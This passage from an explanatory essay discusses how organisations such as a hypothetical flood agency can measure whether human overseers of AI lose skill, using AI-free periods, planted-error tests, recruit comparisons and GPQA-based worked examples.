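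An agency that already uses AI can no longer take a pre-AI baseline, but it can take AI away from a randomly chosen group for two months and test everyone before and after. If that group's scores rise, its members had probably lost skill or got out of the habit of checking carefully. If they don't, the agency can't tell whether its overseers have lost nothing or have lost more than two months of practice can restore.

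New recruits need separate attention regardless of the average scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in existing measurements, which mostly capture how people use the skills they already have rather than whether newcomers are acquiring them. The flood agency should therefore compare each year's recruits with earlier recruits at the same stage.

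### Whether unaided skill is the right standard

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI wears away the abilities the job requires, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers who approve an agent's actions all day have fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt a claim or do the task themselves. To counter this, they recommend measures including regular work without AI, planted errors and rotation between tasks. An overseer who misses a planted error might get a break, a different task or retraining.

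Others think people's skills are shifting to other tasks. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the management researcher Janet Rafner says the aim is for people to "move up the value chain", away from tasks that AI can do. She also warns that unchecked deskilling can weaken people's expertise and organizations' capacity. She and her colleague Jacob Sherson want organizations to track human skills as well as technical progress. But one measure in their framework, employees' "AI self-efficacy", is roughly how capable people feel with AI, so it has the same weakness as the METR developers' estimates.

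Mitchell and her co-authors answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize as they happen. This difference is real and makes oversight harder. Their evidence that people are already losing ability is weaker. It includes self-reports of struggling to pay attention and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, neither of which shows whether reviewers now catch fewer errors.

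The two sides disagree about whether people can judge a kind of work they can no longer do, a question that also arose about nuclear companies and their contractors. The flood agency's tests could help settle it for one kind of work. If the full-time checkers get worse at estimating water levels on their own but better at finding the AI system's errors, their skills have shifted. If they get worse at both, they have lost something that checking requires.

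An organization could also object that the unaided score is irrelevant because its overseers always have tools. An expert quoted by the British Science Media Centre, which gives journalists scientists' reactions to new research, described both sides of this argument for colonoscopy. Some would say it doesn't matter how well doctors see without AI as long as more cancer is found. Others would reply that an AI system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody could supervise it. The Polish results do not clearly support the first view, because doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than the same doctors had before AI was introduced.

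Testing overseers with their usual tools is reasonable, as long as the agency also records what they find alone. Suppose it plants 40 errors, and an AI checker finds 32 of them. Overseers working alone find 24, and overseers working with the checker find 34:

| Who looks for the errors | Found | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers alone | 24 | 60% |
| AI checker alone | 32 | 80% |
| Overseers with the AI checker | 34 | 85% |

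The unaided score of 60% still matters, even though the overseers with the checker did best, because the agency needs people to find the errors the checker misses. If the overseers with the checker accepted all 32 of its findings, they added only two of the eight errors it missed. A better standard than the overall unaided score is therefore the number of errors an overseer can find that the tools miss. Eight errors are too few to measure this well, so the agency should collect errors that get past the checker and use more of them in later tests.

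The unaided score still matters for emergencies in which the tools stop working. The agency could set a lower standard for such emergencies, such as an estimate good enough to decide whether to evacuate a town. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in the Communications of the ACM article, argues more broadly that some skills should be "non-negotiable", including verifying a calculation and analysing information.

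### New kinds of work and new models

For some AI work, no unaided baseline can exist. Suppose the AI system simulates 10,000 possible storms for every street in the country, which no team at the agency ever did. An overseer who can't do this without AI hasn't lost a skill. The agency can still test the parts that people can do, such as working out by hand how deep the water would be on one street or naming the assumption that matters most. The overseers' first scores on these tasks become the baseline, and the agency should note that they were taken after the AI system arrived.

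People also have trouble checking work at which AI outperforms them. The World Economic Forum gives figures for GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly, and by 2026 the leading AI model scored about 94%, although the article warns that the comparison is not perfectly clean. If the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, then:

AI right, expert wrong = 0.94 × 0.35 = 33% of questions

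AI wrong, expert right = 0.06 × 0.65 = 4% of questions

When only one of the two was right, the expert or the AI, it would be the AI about eight times out of nine, so an expert who overruled the AI at every disagreement would make the results worse. The real ratio would differ, since both probably struggle with some of the same questions, but the example still shows why the false-alarm rate matters more as AI improves. The expert can still help by finding evidence of a particular error, such as a source that doesn't support the claim, instead of relying on having reached a different answer.

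The monitoring that Mitchell and her co-authors propose includes tracking whether overseers spend less time on each review, disagree with the AI less often or ask for less information when the stakes are high. An organization can collect these figures from its ordinary records, but a fall in disagreements is ambiguous for the same reason as the regional flood agency's falling count of faults. The paper also warns that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. The agency should treat a change in these figures as a reason to run a planted-error test, not as a finding in itself.

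Each new model also makes somewhat different errors, so last year's test may no longer cover the mistakes overseers face. The agency can keep two sets of planted errors. One stays similar from year to year and contains mistakes any analyst might make, such as a wrong embankment height. The organizer replaces the other whenever the agency changes models, again by having the new model redo old analyses with confirmed answers.

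Suppose that after an upgrade, overseers still catch 80% of the errors in the stable set but only 55% of those in the new set. Their skills are probably intact, but they haven't yet learned how the new model goes wrong, and a few days studying its mistakes might be enough. If the stable score also drops, they need more work without AI. An agency that saw only a combined score of about 68% could not tell which problem it had.
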